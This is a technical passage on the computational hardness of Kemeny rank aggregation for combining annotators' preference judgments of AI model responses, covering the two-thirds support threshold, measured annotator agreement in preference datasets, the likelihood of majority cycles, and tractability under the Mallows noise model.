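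The instance with 172 million responses encodes a trivial question, because the best cut of a single edge is 1. Putting both ends of the edge in the same group adds about M, or four million, to a total distance of about 1.5 × 10¹⁶. The worse ranking's total distance is therefore larger by roughly three parts in ten billion, a difference that someone combining annotators' judgments in practice would have no reason to care about.

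Madarasi's instances are far smaller. His proof starts from graphs in which every vertex has exactly four edges, and it needs only one extra response per edge. Each vertex again has six blocks that admit exactly two cheapest orders, plus six blocks for spacing. Putting a vertex in the second group saves 2M, and every edge with both ends in that group costs M. When each vertex has four edges, these amounts combine to a saving of M/2 per cut edge, apart from a small remainder. (The number of cut edges is four times the size of the second group, minus two for every edge inside it.)

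Here M = 4(3v + 1)², and the list has v(12M + 2) + 2v responses. A graph with seven vertices and 14 edges needs 162,652 responses, about a thousandth of what Peters's construction uses for a single edge. The smallest graph with four edges at every vertex has five vertices and needs 61,460 responses.

These numbers describe the two proofs and are not lower bounds on the size of hard instances. A profile with a few hundred responses might already be too hard for every known exact algorithm. Both constructions use large blocks because that makes the argument easy to verify, and neither Peters nor Madarasi needed to make the lists short, since any polynomial size is enough for NP-hardness. Still, neither theorem gives an example of a hard list anywhere near the lengths that people rank.

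Madarasi also showed that two related problems are as hard for three annotators as they are in general, even when the annotators split two to one on every pair. Deciding whether a given response comes first in some Kemeny ranking is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, and checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete. A small panel therefore doesn't make the worst case any easier for a developer who wants only the best response, or who only wants to verify a ranking produced by a program.

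### The two-thirds threshold

The *pairwise support* of a pair of responses is the number of annotators on the larger side. In both constructions it is two out of three for every pair. Madarasi asked what happens when it has to be higher. Take a fixed number n of annotators, at least three, and allow only profiles in which every pair has support at least s, where s is at least n/2. Then:

- if 3s ≤ 2n, finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard;
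- if 3s > 2n, the majorities form a ranking, and this is the only Kemeny ranking.

The problem is hard when the required support is exactly two thirds of the annotators and easy when it is any higher.

The easy half follows from a counting argument older than Madarasi's paper. Suppose that 3s > 2n and that the majorities still contain a three-cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Each of these majorities has at least s supporters, so there are at least 3s agreements between an annotator and a majority. But no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each annotator agrees with at most two of the three majorities, which gives at most 2n agreements. So 3s ≤ 2n, which contradicts the assumption.

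Longer cycles can't occur either. Every pair of responses has a majority winner, since s is more than half of n. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, if C beats A, then A, B and C form a three-cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle until a three-cycle is left, which the counting argument has excluded.

The majorities therefore form a ranking. Any other ranking overrules at least one majority, so its total distance is larger. To find the ranking, a program counts how many other responses each response beats and sorts by that number. With m responses, the top one beats m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on. This is practical even for thousands of responses.

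For the hard half, Madarasi builds larger panels out of three annotators. When s is more than n/2, he copies each of the three rankings 2s − n times and adds 2n − 3s pairs, each consisting of a ranking and its exact reverse. With ten annotators and a support of six, he uses two copies of each ranking and two such pairs. A majority of two of the three original annotators now has four supporters from the copies and two from the pairs, for a total of six. The cycles and the Kemeny rankings stay the same.

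This recipe fails when n is even and s is exactly half of n, because every comparison would tie and every ranking would be a Kemeny ranking. For four annotators, Madarasi uses a separate construction in which some pairs tie and the others split three to one. The construction needs both kinds of pair because the problem with four annotators is easy whenever all the margins are equal.

### What the threshold requires of small panels

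The condition 3s > 2n has to hold on every pair. For small panels, rounding makes it demanding.

| Annotators | Support required on every pair | Largest minority allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 25 | 17 | 8 |

Three annotators meet the condition only if they agree on every pair, which means they submitted the same ranking and there was nothing to combine. The guarantee is more useful with four annotators, because one may dissent on each pair, and it can be a different one each time. Five or six annotators still allow only one dissenter per pair.

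A profile that fails the condition loses the guarantee but can still be easy, because the majorities may form a ranking anyway. If three annotators rank the responses A B C, A C B and B A C, two of the three pairs split two to one, yet the majorities give the ranking A B C. A program can check whether the majorities form a ranking by building the majority graph and looking for cycles, without knowing the supports in advance.

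Even a cycle may affect only a few responses. Suppose three annotators rank five responses A B C D E, B C A D E and C A B E D. The majorities on A, B and C form a cycle, but all three annotators rank these responses above D and E, and two of them prefer D to E. Every Kemeny ranking therefore starts with one of the cycle's three rotations (A B C, B C A or C A B), which are equally good, and ends with D E.

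With three annotators, this kind of simplification is always available. A unanimous pair can't lie in a three-cycle, because the majorities in the cycle would need at least 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 votes, and three annotators can supply only six, two each. Milosz, Hamel and Pierrot proved in 2018 that a Kemeny ranking of three rankings overrules a majority only on pairs that lie in a three-cycle, so a program can fix the order of every pair outside these cycles before searching. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) gives a new proof and a stronger version of the result.

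This shortcut fails for larger panels. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found counterexamples for every odd number of annotators from five up. One has nine annotators and only four responses. Four annotators rank them B C D A, three rank them A C D B and two rank them D A B C. The majorities are:

| Majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| C over D | 7 to 2 | 5 |
| B over C | 6 to 3 | 3 |
| D over A | 6 to 3 | 3 |
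| A over B | 5 to 4 | 1 |
| A over C | 5 to 4 | 1 |
| D over B | 5 to 4 | 1 |

A, C and D form a three-cycle, and so do B, C and D. Overruling the majorities for A over C and D over B breaks both with the smallest total margin, 2. That leaves a longer cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Breaking it adds at least 1 to the total, and the smallest addition comes from overruling the majority for A over B, a pair that is in no three-cycle. The only Kemeny ranking is B C D A. A program that had fixed A above B in advance would have missed it.

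The profiles in the two hardness proofs are also less like real panels than "two to one" suggests, because their annotators agree less often than they would by chance. When three annotators split two to one on a pair of responses, only one of the three possible pairings of annotators agrees. If they split this way on every pair, the average agreement rate, meaning the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same answer, is one third. Annotators who ranked the responses at random would agree half the time and would be unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs.

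A high average agreement rate does not make the problem easy, because it can hide a small group of responses that are hard to rank. We can add nine times as many new responses to one of the hard profiles and have all three annotators place them at the bottom in the same order. About 99% of all pairs are then unanimous and the average agreement rate is above 99%, but finding a Kemeny ranking still requires solving the original problem for the top tenth of the list. Nothing suggests that ordinary annotators would produce such a hard group of responses. The threshold avoids this problem with averages because it applies to every pair separately.

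## How much annotators disagree in preference datasets

Two people who have to pick the better of two model responses usually agree 65% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many pairs of responses therefore fall short of the two-thirds threshold. But a Kemeny ranking is hard to find only if the majorities also form cycles, and we can count cycles in very few preference datasets.

### Measured agreement

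The older figures come from a 2020 dataset, described by Gooding and Mansoor, in which annotators chose the better of two summaries of the same text. Two annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons, but the rate depended on how much the summaries differed. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when they compared two summaries by the same model, and about 80% of the time when they compared a baseline model's summary with one written by a person. After the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%.

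Gooding and Mansoor also tested whether contested comparisons are worth keeping by training reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with the least agreement produced a clearly worse model than the others. The most accurate model came from a set with the dataset's usual mix of clear and contested comparisons, not from the set with the most agreement. Developers therefore have some reason to keep the disagreements and decide how to combine them.

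Newer measurements vary more, partly because they use different scales. For *TaP* (2025), a system that generates preference data automatically, people judged 300 sampled items and agreed almost 80% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% in other work. AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, so a panel of AI judges may produce fewer conflicts than a panel of people. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators gave each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. When exactly two agree, one of the three pairs of annotators matches, so the pairwise agreement rate is 39% + 53%/3, or about 57%. This is lower than 72%, but with four labels, random answers would agree only 25% of the time.

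The most detailed measurements are of MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. Jha found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. On 27.6% of pairs, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Within that subset, the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. All four annotators therefore gave the same verdict on only about 21% of all pairs.

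*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses a narrower definition of disagreement. A pair counts as diverging only if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs diverge, as do 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, for which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Annotators on both sides had strong preferences in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Together with Jha's figures, this leaves about 40% of MultiPref pairs in between, where some annotators called a tie or nobody had a strong preference.

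Disagreement was concentrated on close calls for the summaries, but that may not always be the case. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers reached different verdicts on 48% of pairs when the two models were closely matched and on 51% when one was much better. However, the gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between two responses, because a good model can still write a poor answer.

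### Errors, ambiguous prompts and lasting differences

The Kemeny rule can average out independent mistakes, but not differences in how annotators read a prompt or in what they value. Collecting more judgments measures these differences more precisely but does not remove them.

Asking the same person twice can reveal unstable judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) when their original preference had been slight and 74% (34 of 46) otherwise.

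This is a small sample, but it suggests that agreement between people can be low even without differences between them. Suppose everyone prefers the same response but picks it only 80% of the time. Two people would then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, and one person who answered twice would give the same answer equally often. We can't use agreement between annotators to tell this case from one in which people have firm but different preferences.

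Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded judgments don't reflect real preferences. Some annotators have no opinion but answer because the task requires it, and others form an opinion on the spot from whatever detail stands out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such errors are a problem for any voting rule, because they lean in one direction and so don't cancel out as the number of annotators grows.

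Ambiguous prompts can divide even careful annotators. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the software in the first person, and the other displays a command line. The user could have wanted either. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963. Rewriting such a prompt may help more than adding annotators. Instructions can be ambiguous too. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking the same people twice won't reveal this, because each may apply their own reading consistently.

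Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the apparent causes. The percentages add up to more than 100% in each dataset because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
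| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The row for errors covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have considered minor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than careless annotation. That fits the table, where length is the most common cause, but they inferred the causes from the examples. An annotator who chose the shorter answer may consistently prefer short answers or may have been tired. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeated judgments from the same people.

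Lasting differences in annotators' values are the hardest source of disagreement to isolate. The categories for safety and refusals probably contain some, and some researchers deliberately ask annotators to express them. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues told 3,603 annotators in five countries to judge responses only by their own preferences, values and interests. Low agreement in a dataset collected this way doesn't mean the annotators did poor work.

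Disagreement also doesn't always mean that people object to each other's choices. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three participants. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. If the participants had been forced to rank the responses, they might well have disagreed about the order of two that most of them found acceptable.

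### From agreement rates to majorities

The two-thirds threshold concerns the size of the majority on each pair, while datasets usually report agreement rates. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response in a pair. If there are only two possible answers, two randomly chosen annotators agree when both belong to the majority or both belong to the minority. The agreement rate a is therefore

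a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Agreement rate (a) | Majority share (p) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 73% | 0.84 |
| 63% | 0.75 |
| 56% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 |

The formula holds for one pair at a time. Applying it to a dataset's average agreement rate assumes that every pair has the same majority share, so we can't conclude from a rate of 63% or 73% that a dataset is safely above two thirds.

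Suppose annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half. Their agreement rate is 100% on the first half and 50% on the second, which averages to 75%. The formula converts this to a majority share of 0.85, but the actual share is only 0.5, well below two thirds, on half the pairs.

An average agreement rate is a poor guide to how many pairs exceed the two-thirds threshold. If average agreement is 73%, every pair could have a majority share of 0.84, or 61% of pairs could have a majority share of exactly two thirds (where agreement is 56%) while annotators are unanimous on the rest. If average agreement is 63%, up to 83% of pairs could fail to exceed two thirds.

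Real datasets contain both unanimous votes and even splits, such as annotators' 22-to-0 and 11-to-11 votes on summaries, so it would help if datasets reported the whole distribution of majority shares. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) plots this distribution for four preference datasets, one of which uses reward models instead of human annotators. Many other open datasets were unsuitable because each annotator judged different responses.

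Small panels make even these distributions hard to interpret. With three annotators and no ties, the majority share is always two thirds or one. If a population is evenly split, three people drawn at random from it will be unanimous a quarter of the time. The two-thirds guarantee applies to the panel's own votes, so a developer can use it to establish that the Kemeny ranking is easy to compute but can learn little from it about what a larger group would prefer.

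### The chance of a cycle

Falling short of two thirds doesn't by itself produce a cycle. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. A cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A needs at least two votes for each preference, or six in total. A ranking can supply at most two of these votes, so every annotator must supply two. This happens with majorities for all three preferences only if the annotators hold the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, one each, which they can do in six ways. The opposite cycle can also arise in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18.

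Adding annotators raises this chance only slightly, to 6.9% with five and about 8.8% as the number grows without limit. The number of cycles increases much more when there are more responses to rank. Nine responses contain 84 groups of three, so three random annotators produce about 4.7 three-cycles on average (84/18).

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of all m responses and that the annotators draw their rankings independently. Under Impartial Culture, where every ranking is equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle with three or more annotators satisfies

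chance of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂m)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance approaches certainty exponentially fast as the list grows. (It is the number of responses that has to grow. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the result as one about growing numbers of annotators.)

Splitting the list into separate groups of three responses gives such a bound. With three random annotators, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, independently of the other groups. The chance that at least one group contains a cycle is therefore at least 16% for nine responses, 44% for 30 and 90% for 120. The true chance is higher because this calculation ignores cycles that involve responses from different groups.

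Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the *Luce model*, in which each response has a positive weight and better responses have larger weights. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later response from those remaining in the same way. A response with weight 4 ranks above a response with weight 1 in 80% of rankings. The theorem still holds if all weights stay between two fixed limits, because every group of three responses then has some minimum chance of forming a cycle.

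That minimum can be very small. The chance of a cycle among three responses falls quickly as annotators agree more. The following figures show this for three annotators under the Luce model.

| Weights of the three responses | Average agreement rate | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 60% | 2.5% |
| 9, 3, 1 | 69% | 0.8% |
| 16, 4, 1 | 75% | 0.3% |

The average agreement rate can also be misleading here. Suppose that annotators all rank the responses to half the prompts the same way and rank the responses to the other half at random. Their agreement rate is 75%, as in the last row, but cycles occur on 2.8% of the prompts, about nine times as often as in that row.

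The theorem also implies that long lists rarely have a clear winner. With three annotators, the chance that one response beats every other by majority falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of responses. So a developer who wants only the best response may still face a cycle at the top.

### How well the assumptions fit real annotators

Impartial Culture describes most preference data poorly because it implies an agreement rate of 50%. The Luce model fits better but still doesn't account for the 22-to-0 cases. If some responses are so bad that almost nobody prefers them, the model's weights have no useful lower limit, and the guaranteed minimum chance of a cycle becomes negligible for any list that people would rank.

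The assumption of independent draws from one distribution is also doubtful, because it excludes groups of annotators with consistently different preferences. In the Luce model, all annotators have the same tendencies and differ only by chance, so the model doesn't fit a pool where some people always prefer short answers and others always prefer long ones.

Annotators may not have strict rankings either. People call ties and change their minds, and AI judges can contradict themselves within a single set of comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested this on long answers to questions by checking each judge's verdicts on sets of three answers for cycles. GPT-4o's verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. These models are no longer current, but the last two rates are higher than an unlimited number of random but self-consistent annotators would produce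 when their votes are combined. When a developer collects pairwise verdicts from AI judges, some of the cycles may therefore come from individual judges rather than from disagreement between them.

The main limitation of Liu and colleagues' theorem for human data is that it describes what happens as the number of responses grows, and people seldom rank more than nine. For three responses, Liu and colleagues drew random proportions for the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of the mixtures. That figure covers the whole range of possible populations, and real ones may cluster in a part of that range with far fewer cycles. The theorem seems most relevant to large groups of similar answers from a single model, such as those that GRPO generates, and only if several judges rank them all.

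### Cycles in real data

No one seems to have published how often people's rankings of model responses produce majority cycles. The closest work is *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), which uses data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which a language model wrote statements for groups of people to deliberate on. The data contain 2,710 small elections, each with five people who ranked four statements. Before fitting a reward model, Nasipuri and colleagues removed a feedback arc set from any majority graph that had cycles, but they didn't report how many graphs had them.

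Cycles would be easy to count because each election has only six pairs of statements, and five strict rankings can't produce a tie. The 2,710 elections contain 10,840 groups of three statements, and about 750 of these would form cycles if the rankings were random. A count far below 750 would be direct evidence that agreement among annotators suppresses cycles in this kind of data.

A second suitable collection is CoVal, for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each person saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each by personal preference. OpenAI used the results to look for possible changes to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

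Ordinary preference datasets rarely allow such a count. It requires at least three responses to the same prompt, judgments on every pair of them, and several annotators per pair, with their individual answers available. It also matters whether the same annotators judge all the pairs, because if different people compare A with B, B with C and C with A, a cycle may reflect who judged which pair. Small panels can also produce cycles by chance. In every row of the Luce table above except the first, the population's majorities form a ranking, so any cycle comes from drawing only three annotators.

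Dong and colleagues examined ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They estimated how much of a reward model's error comes from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. This error rose as they gave the model a more detailed representation of the items, because it could then distinguish items it had previously treated as the same. The error doesn't measure how often preferences form cycles, because it can occur without any. For example, if annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, there is no cycle, but Bradley-Terry scores can't fit these preferences exactly.

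Elections offer a rough comparison. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that one candidate beat each of the others by majority in 536 of 538 ranked elections in the United States and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 74% of 22,309 online polls. These figures don't translate directly into cycle rates, because a tie can also leave an election without such a candidate, and an election with one can still have a cycle among the other candidates.

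*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) lets us separate ties from cycles. In 86% of its elections, one candidate beats all the others. In another 8%, some candidate loses to nobody but ties with at least one other. In the remaining 6%, every candidate loses to someone. These elections must all contain a cycle, because if we keep moving from a candidate to one who beats them, we eventually return to a candidate we have already visited. For rankings of cities, the first two shares are 37% and 28%, which leaves 35% with a cycle of this kind. Both 6% and 35% are minimums for the share of elections with cycles, because an election with an unbeaten candidate can still have a cycle among the other candidates.

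Cycles also occur when the stakes are high. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that amendments to a 1953 farm spending bill formed a cycle in the US House of Representatives. But rates of cycles vary widely between political elections and city rankings, so it's risky to borrow a rate from another field. A developer with full rankings can measure the rate directly. Even if there were a cycle among four responses, it wouldn't make the Kemeny ranking hard to find.

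### Two opposed groups

Strong disagreement can also make the computation trivial. Suppose five annotators rank four responses A B C D and another five rank them D C B A. The annotators then split five to five on each of the six pairs, so every margin is zero. Any ranking disagrees with five annotators on each pair, for a total distance of 30. All 24 possible rankings are therefore Kemeny rankings, and a program can return any of them without searching.

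The result is arbitrary because it depends on how the program breaks ties, perhaps only on the order in which someone entered the responses. If an eleventh annotator joins, that person's preference wins every pair by one vote, so their ranking becomes the only Kemeny ranking. The same happens if there are 500 people on each side and one more joins.

Opposed groups may still agree about some responses. If both groups rank a response with a serious factual error last, every Kemeny ranking also puts it last, and only the order of the others remains open. If the groups rank three other responses in exactly opposite orders, those three can appear in any of six orders.

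Real populations can split almost evenly. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young people in Malaysia, in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. If annotators with these views compared two answers that took opposite sides, which answer won a majority could depend on how many people the developer recruited from each region.

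An agreement rate alone can't distinguish a population split into two opposed groups from one that answers at random. If the population is large and the groups are equal in size, two randomly chosen people agree half the time, just as they would if everyone flipped a coin. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because members of opposed groups would repeat their earlier choices, while people flipping coins would do so only about half the time.

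Exact ties are unlikely in a large panel, because people don't follow their group on every pair. If two groups of 500 have opposite rankings and each member follows their group's preference on a given pair 84% of the time, the margins typically fall within about 23 votes of zero, and chance decides which side wins each pair. These accidental majorities can form cycles, so finding the exact Kemeny ranking of a long list may require a long search. But the search makes little difference, because even a ranking that overruled every majority would have a total distance only about 4% above the minimum.

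With or without such noise, the Kemeny rule minimizes only the total distance to the annotators' rankings, so it does not favor a compromise between the groups. In the example with ten annotators, the ranking A B C D is at distance 0 from the first group's ranking and 6 from the second's, while B D A C is at distance 3 from both. Both have the same total distance over the ten annotators, so they are equally good under the rule.

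## Annotators who make random errors around one shared ranking

When annotators all have the same ranking in mind and differ only because they make random mistakes, computer scientists have proved that finding an exact Kemeny ranking is usually tractable, even for long lists. Random mistakes seldom move a response far from its true position, so a program can start from a good first guess and search only the rankings near it. However, the proofs need strong assumptions, and the running times they guarantee are often too long to be useful in practice.

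### The Mallows model and maximum likelihood

The statistician Colin Mallows introduced the standard model of such mistakes in 1957. Let c be the central ranking, which all annotators share, and let d(r, c) be the Kendall tau distance between c and a ranking r. An annotator submits r with

probability of r = φ^d(r, c) / Z

The number φ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the noise. Each additional pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by φ. If φ is 0, everyone submits the central ranking, and if φ is 1, the model becomes Impartial Culture. The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. For m responses, it equals (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

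With the central ranking A B C and φ = 1/2, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Ranking | Distance from A B C | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0 | 38% |
| B A C, A C B | 1 | 19% each |
| B C A, C A B | 2 | 9.5% each |
| C B A | 3 | 4.8% |

*A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes an equivalent process. An annotator judges each pair separately, is right with probability p, and starts over if the answers contain a cycle. Here φ = (1 − p)/p, so φ = 1/2 corresponds to p = 2/3. Because of the restarts, annotators are more often right about pairs that are further apart in the shared ranking. In the example, they order the neighbours A and B correctly 67% of the time but A and C 76% of the time. For the same φ, a formula in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski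 and Kraiczy, 2024) gives 99.6% for two responses ten places apart, however long the list is.

The Kemeny ranking is the most likely central ranking under this model. If n annotators work independently, the probability of their whole profile is the product of their separate probabilities:

probability of the profile = φ^(total distance from c) / Zⁿ

Neither φ nor Z depends on which ranking is the central one. Since φ is less than 1, the probability is largest when the total distance is smallest, and a Kemeny ranking minimizes that distance. A developer therefore doesn't need to know φ to find the central ranking that maximizes the probability.

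This derivation gives every annotator the same φ, a condition that *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) states. If annotators differ in reliability, the most likely ranking minimises the sum of their distances, each weighted by that annotator's ln(1/φ). An annotator with φ = 1/4 then counts twice as much as one with φ = 1/2. The weights change the margins in the majority graph, but finding the ranking still requires finding the lightest feedback arc set.

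### One noisy comparison per pair

The first tractability proof concerns even sparser data, with a single comparison for each pair of responses. In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) assume that errors are independent and that each comparison is correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ, for some constant γ > 0. They seek the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which is the Kemeny problem with every margin equal to 1. This problem is NP-hard if the comparisons can be arbitrary.

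With random errors, the ranking that best fits the data is probably close to the true one. A ranking that differs from the true one on D pairs can fit the data at least as well only if at least half of those D comparisons are wrong, which happens with probability at most e^(−2Dγ²). If comparisons are correct 84% of the time, so that γ = 0.34, the bound is 10% for D = 10 and about one in ten billion for D = 100. This bound applies to a single wrong ranking, and there are many. Braverman and Mossel show that, once total displacement exceeds some multiple of m, the probability that any one ranking fits as well as the true one falls faster than the number of rankings at that displacement grows.

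With high probability, the best ranking therefore has these properties:

- The displacements of all m responses, meaning the numbers of places between their positions in the best ranking and in the true one, add up to at most a constant times m.
- No single response is displaced by more than a constant times log m.

The second property can be derived from the first. Suppose a response sits far too low in the ranking. It probably won most of its comparisons with the responses wrongly placed above it, so moving it back up would almost certainly improve the ranking. This could fail only if many nearby responses were also far out of place, which the limit on total displacement rules out.

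A program can exploit this closeness with a narrower form of dynamic programming. Suppose a rough ranking places every response within k positions of its place in the best ranking. The program cuts the rough ranking in the middle. Any response more than k places from the cut must be in the same half of the best ranking. Only the 2k responses around the cut could belong to either half, so there are at most 2^(2k) ways to divide the list. The program cuts each half again in the same way, stores the best order for every possible set of responses in each segment, and combines the stored results.

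To obtain the rough ranking, Braverman and Mossel insert the responses one at a time. The best ranking is close to the true one both before and after an insertion, so no response has to move far, and the program can repair the order by searching a narrow band. A later version of the work, *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009), gives the running time of one such search as about m × k² × 2^(6k) steps. For 1,000 responses and a billion steps per second, ignoring constant factors, this gives the following times.

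| Places each response may move (k) | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 0.06 milliseconds |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 7.5 hours |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.7 million years |

If k is a constant times log m, then 2^(6k) is a fixed power of m, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time. The running time in the 2007 paper is m^O(γ⁻⁴), so the exponent is at most some constant times 1/γ⁴, and halving γ multiplies that bound by 16. The 2009 paper reduces the dependence to roughly 1/γ³.

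In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) calculated that the exponent in the original analysis's running-time bound is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2e)⁴, where e is the chance of an error. If two annotators agree 72% of the time, as in the older data on summaries, and every pair is equally difficult, the exponent is about 570,000. This is an upper bound from a proof, not a measured running time, but it is too large for a developer to conclude from the theorem that any particular list is manageable.

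### Cheaper methods for the same data

A developer who only needs a ranking close to the true one can use a much faster algorithm, such as Geissmann and colleagues' RiffleSort. It inserts responses in batches and then repairs the order locally, which takes time proportional to m log m, about as long as sorting without errors. The result may not be a Kemeny ranking, but the same bounds hold for its displacement from the true ranking, a constant times m in total and a constant times log m for any one response. The guarantee requires every pair to have the same error rate, and that rate must be below 1/4, which corresponds to an agreement rate above 62.5%.

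Counting wins also works well. Kunisky, Spielman and Yu (2024) showed in *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* that sorting the responses by number of wins puts only a vanishing share of pairs in the wrong order when γ is much larger than 1/√m. If γ is much smaller than that, no method does better than guessing, however long it runs. For 10,000 responses, 1/√m is 0.01, so in very long lists even slightly informative comparisons can be enough.

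Above the limit, counting wins also comes close to the exact optimum. Kunisky and colleagues score a ranking by the number of comparisons it agrees with minus the number it contradicts. As the number of responses grows, the gap between the score from counting wins and the best possible score shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the best score. The gap can still be large in absolute terms. Braverman and Mossel note that sorting m responses by wins typically scores worse than the true ranking by nearly m^1.5. Ignoring constants, that is about 30,000 for 1,000 responses, which is small relative to the 499,500 comparisons.

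### What several complete rankings add

Complete rankings are more informative than separate comparisons because annotators who rank a list can't contradict themselves. In the Mallows model, the probability that an annotator puts the truly best response first approaches 1 − φ as the list grows, or about half when φ = 1/2. With one independent comparison per pair, the chance that the best of m responses wins the most comparisons falls roughly as 1/√m.

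With several rankings, a program can also get a simple first guess by sorting the responses by average position. In each annotator's ranking, the chance that a response lies i or more places from its true position shrinks exponentially with i, and averaging over n annotators cancels some of the errors. Braverman and Mossel show that, for a fixed n and a long enough list of m responses, every average lies within a constant times log m/(θn) of the true position, where θ = ln(1/φ) is larger when annotators are more accurate. The program can then find the exact Kemeny ranking by searching only rankings that keep each response near its place in the first guess.

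The Kemeny ranking must lie inside that band, and most of the proof concerns this point. It uses the fact that more than two thirds of the annotators correctly order every pair that is far enough apart in the central ranking. Cycles can therefore arise only among responses that are close together. The running time is approximately

m^(1 + O(1/(θn))) × 2^O(1/θ + 1/θ²) × log² m

As the number of annotators grows, the exponent of m approaches 1, so the running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. As before, the constants are too large to be useful. For φ = 1/2, many annotators and a failure probability of at most about 1/m, the proof guarantees only that the Kemeny ranking lies within about 1,270 positions of the first guess.

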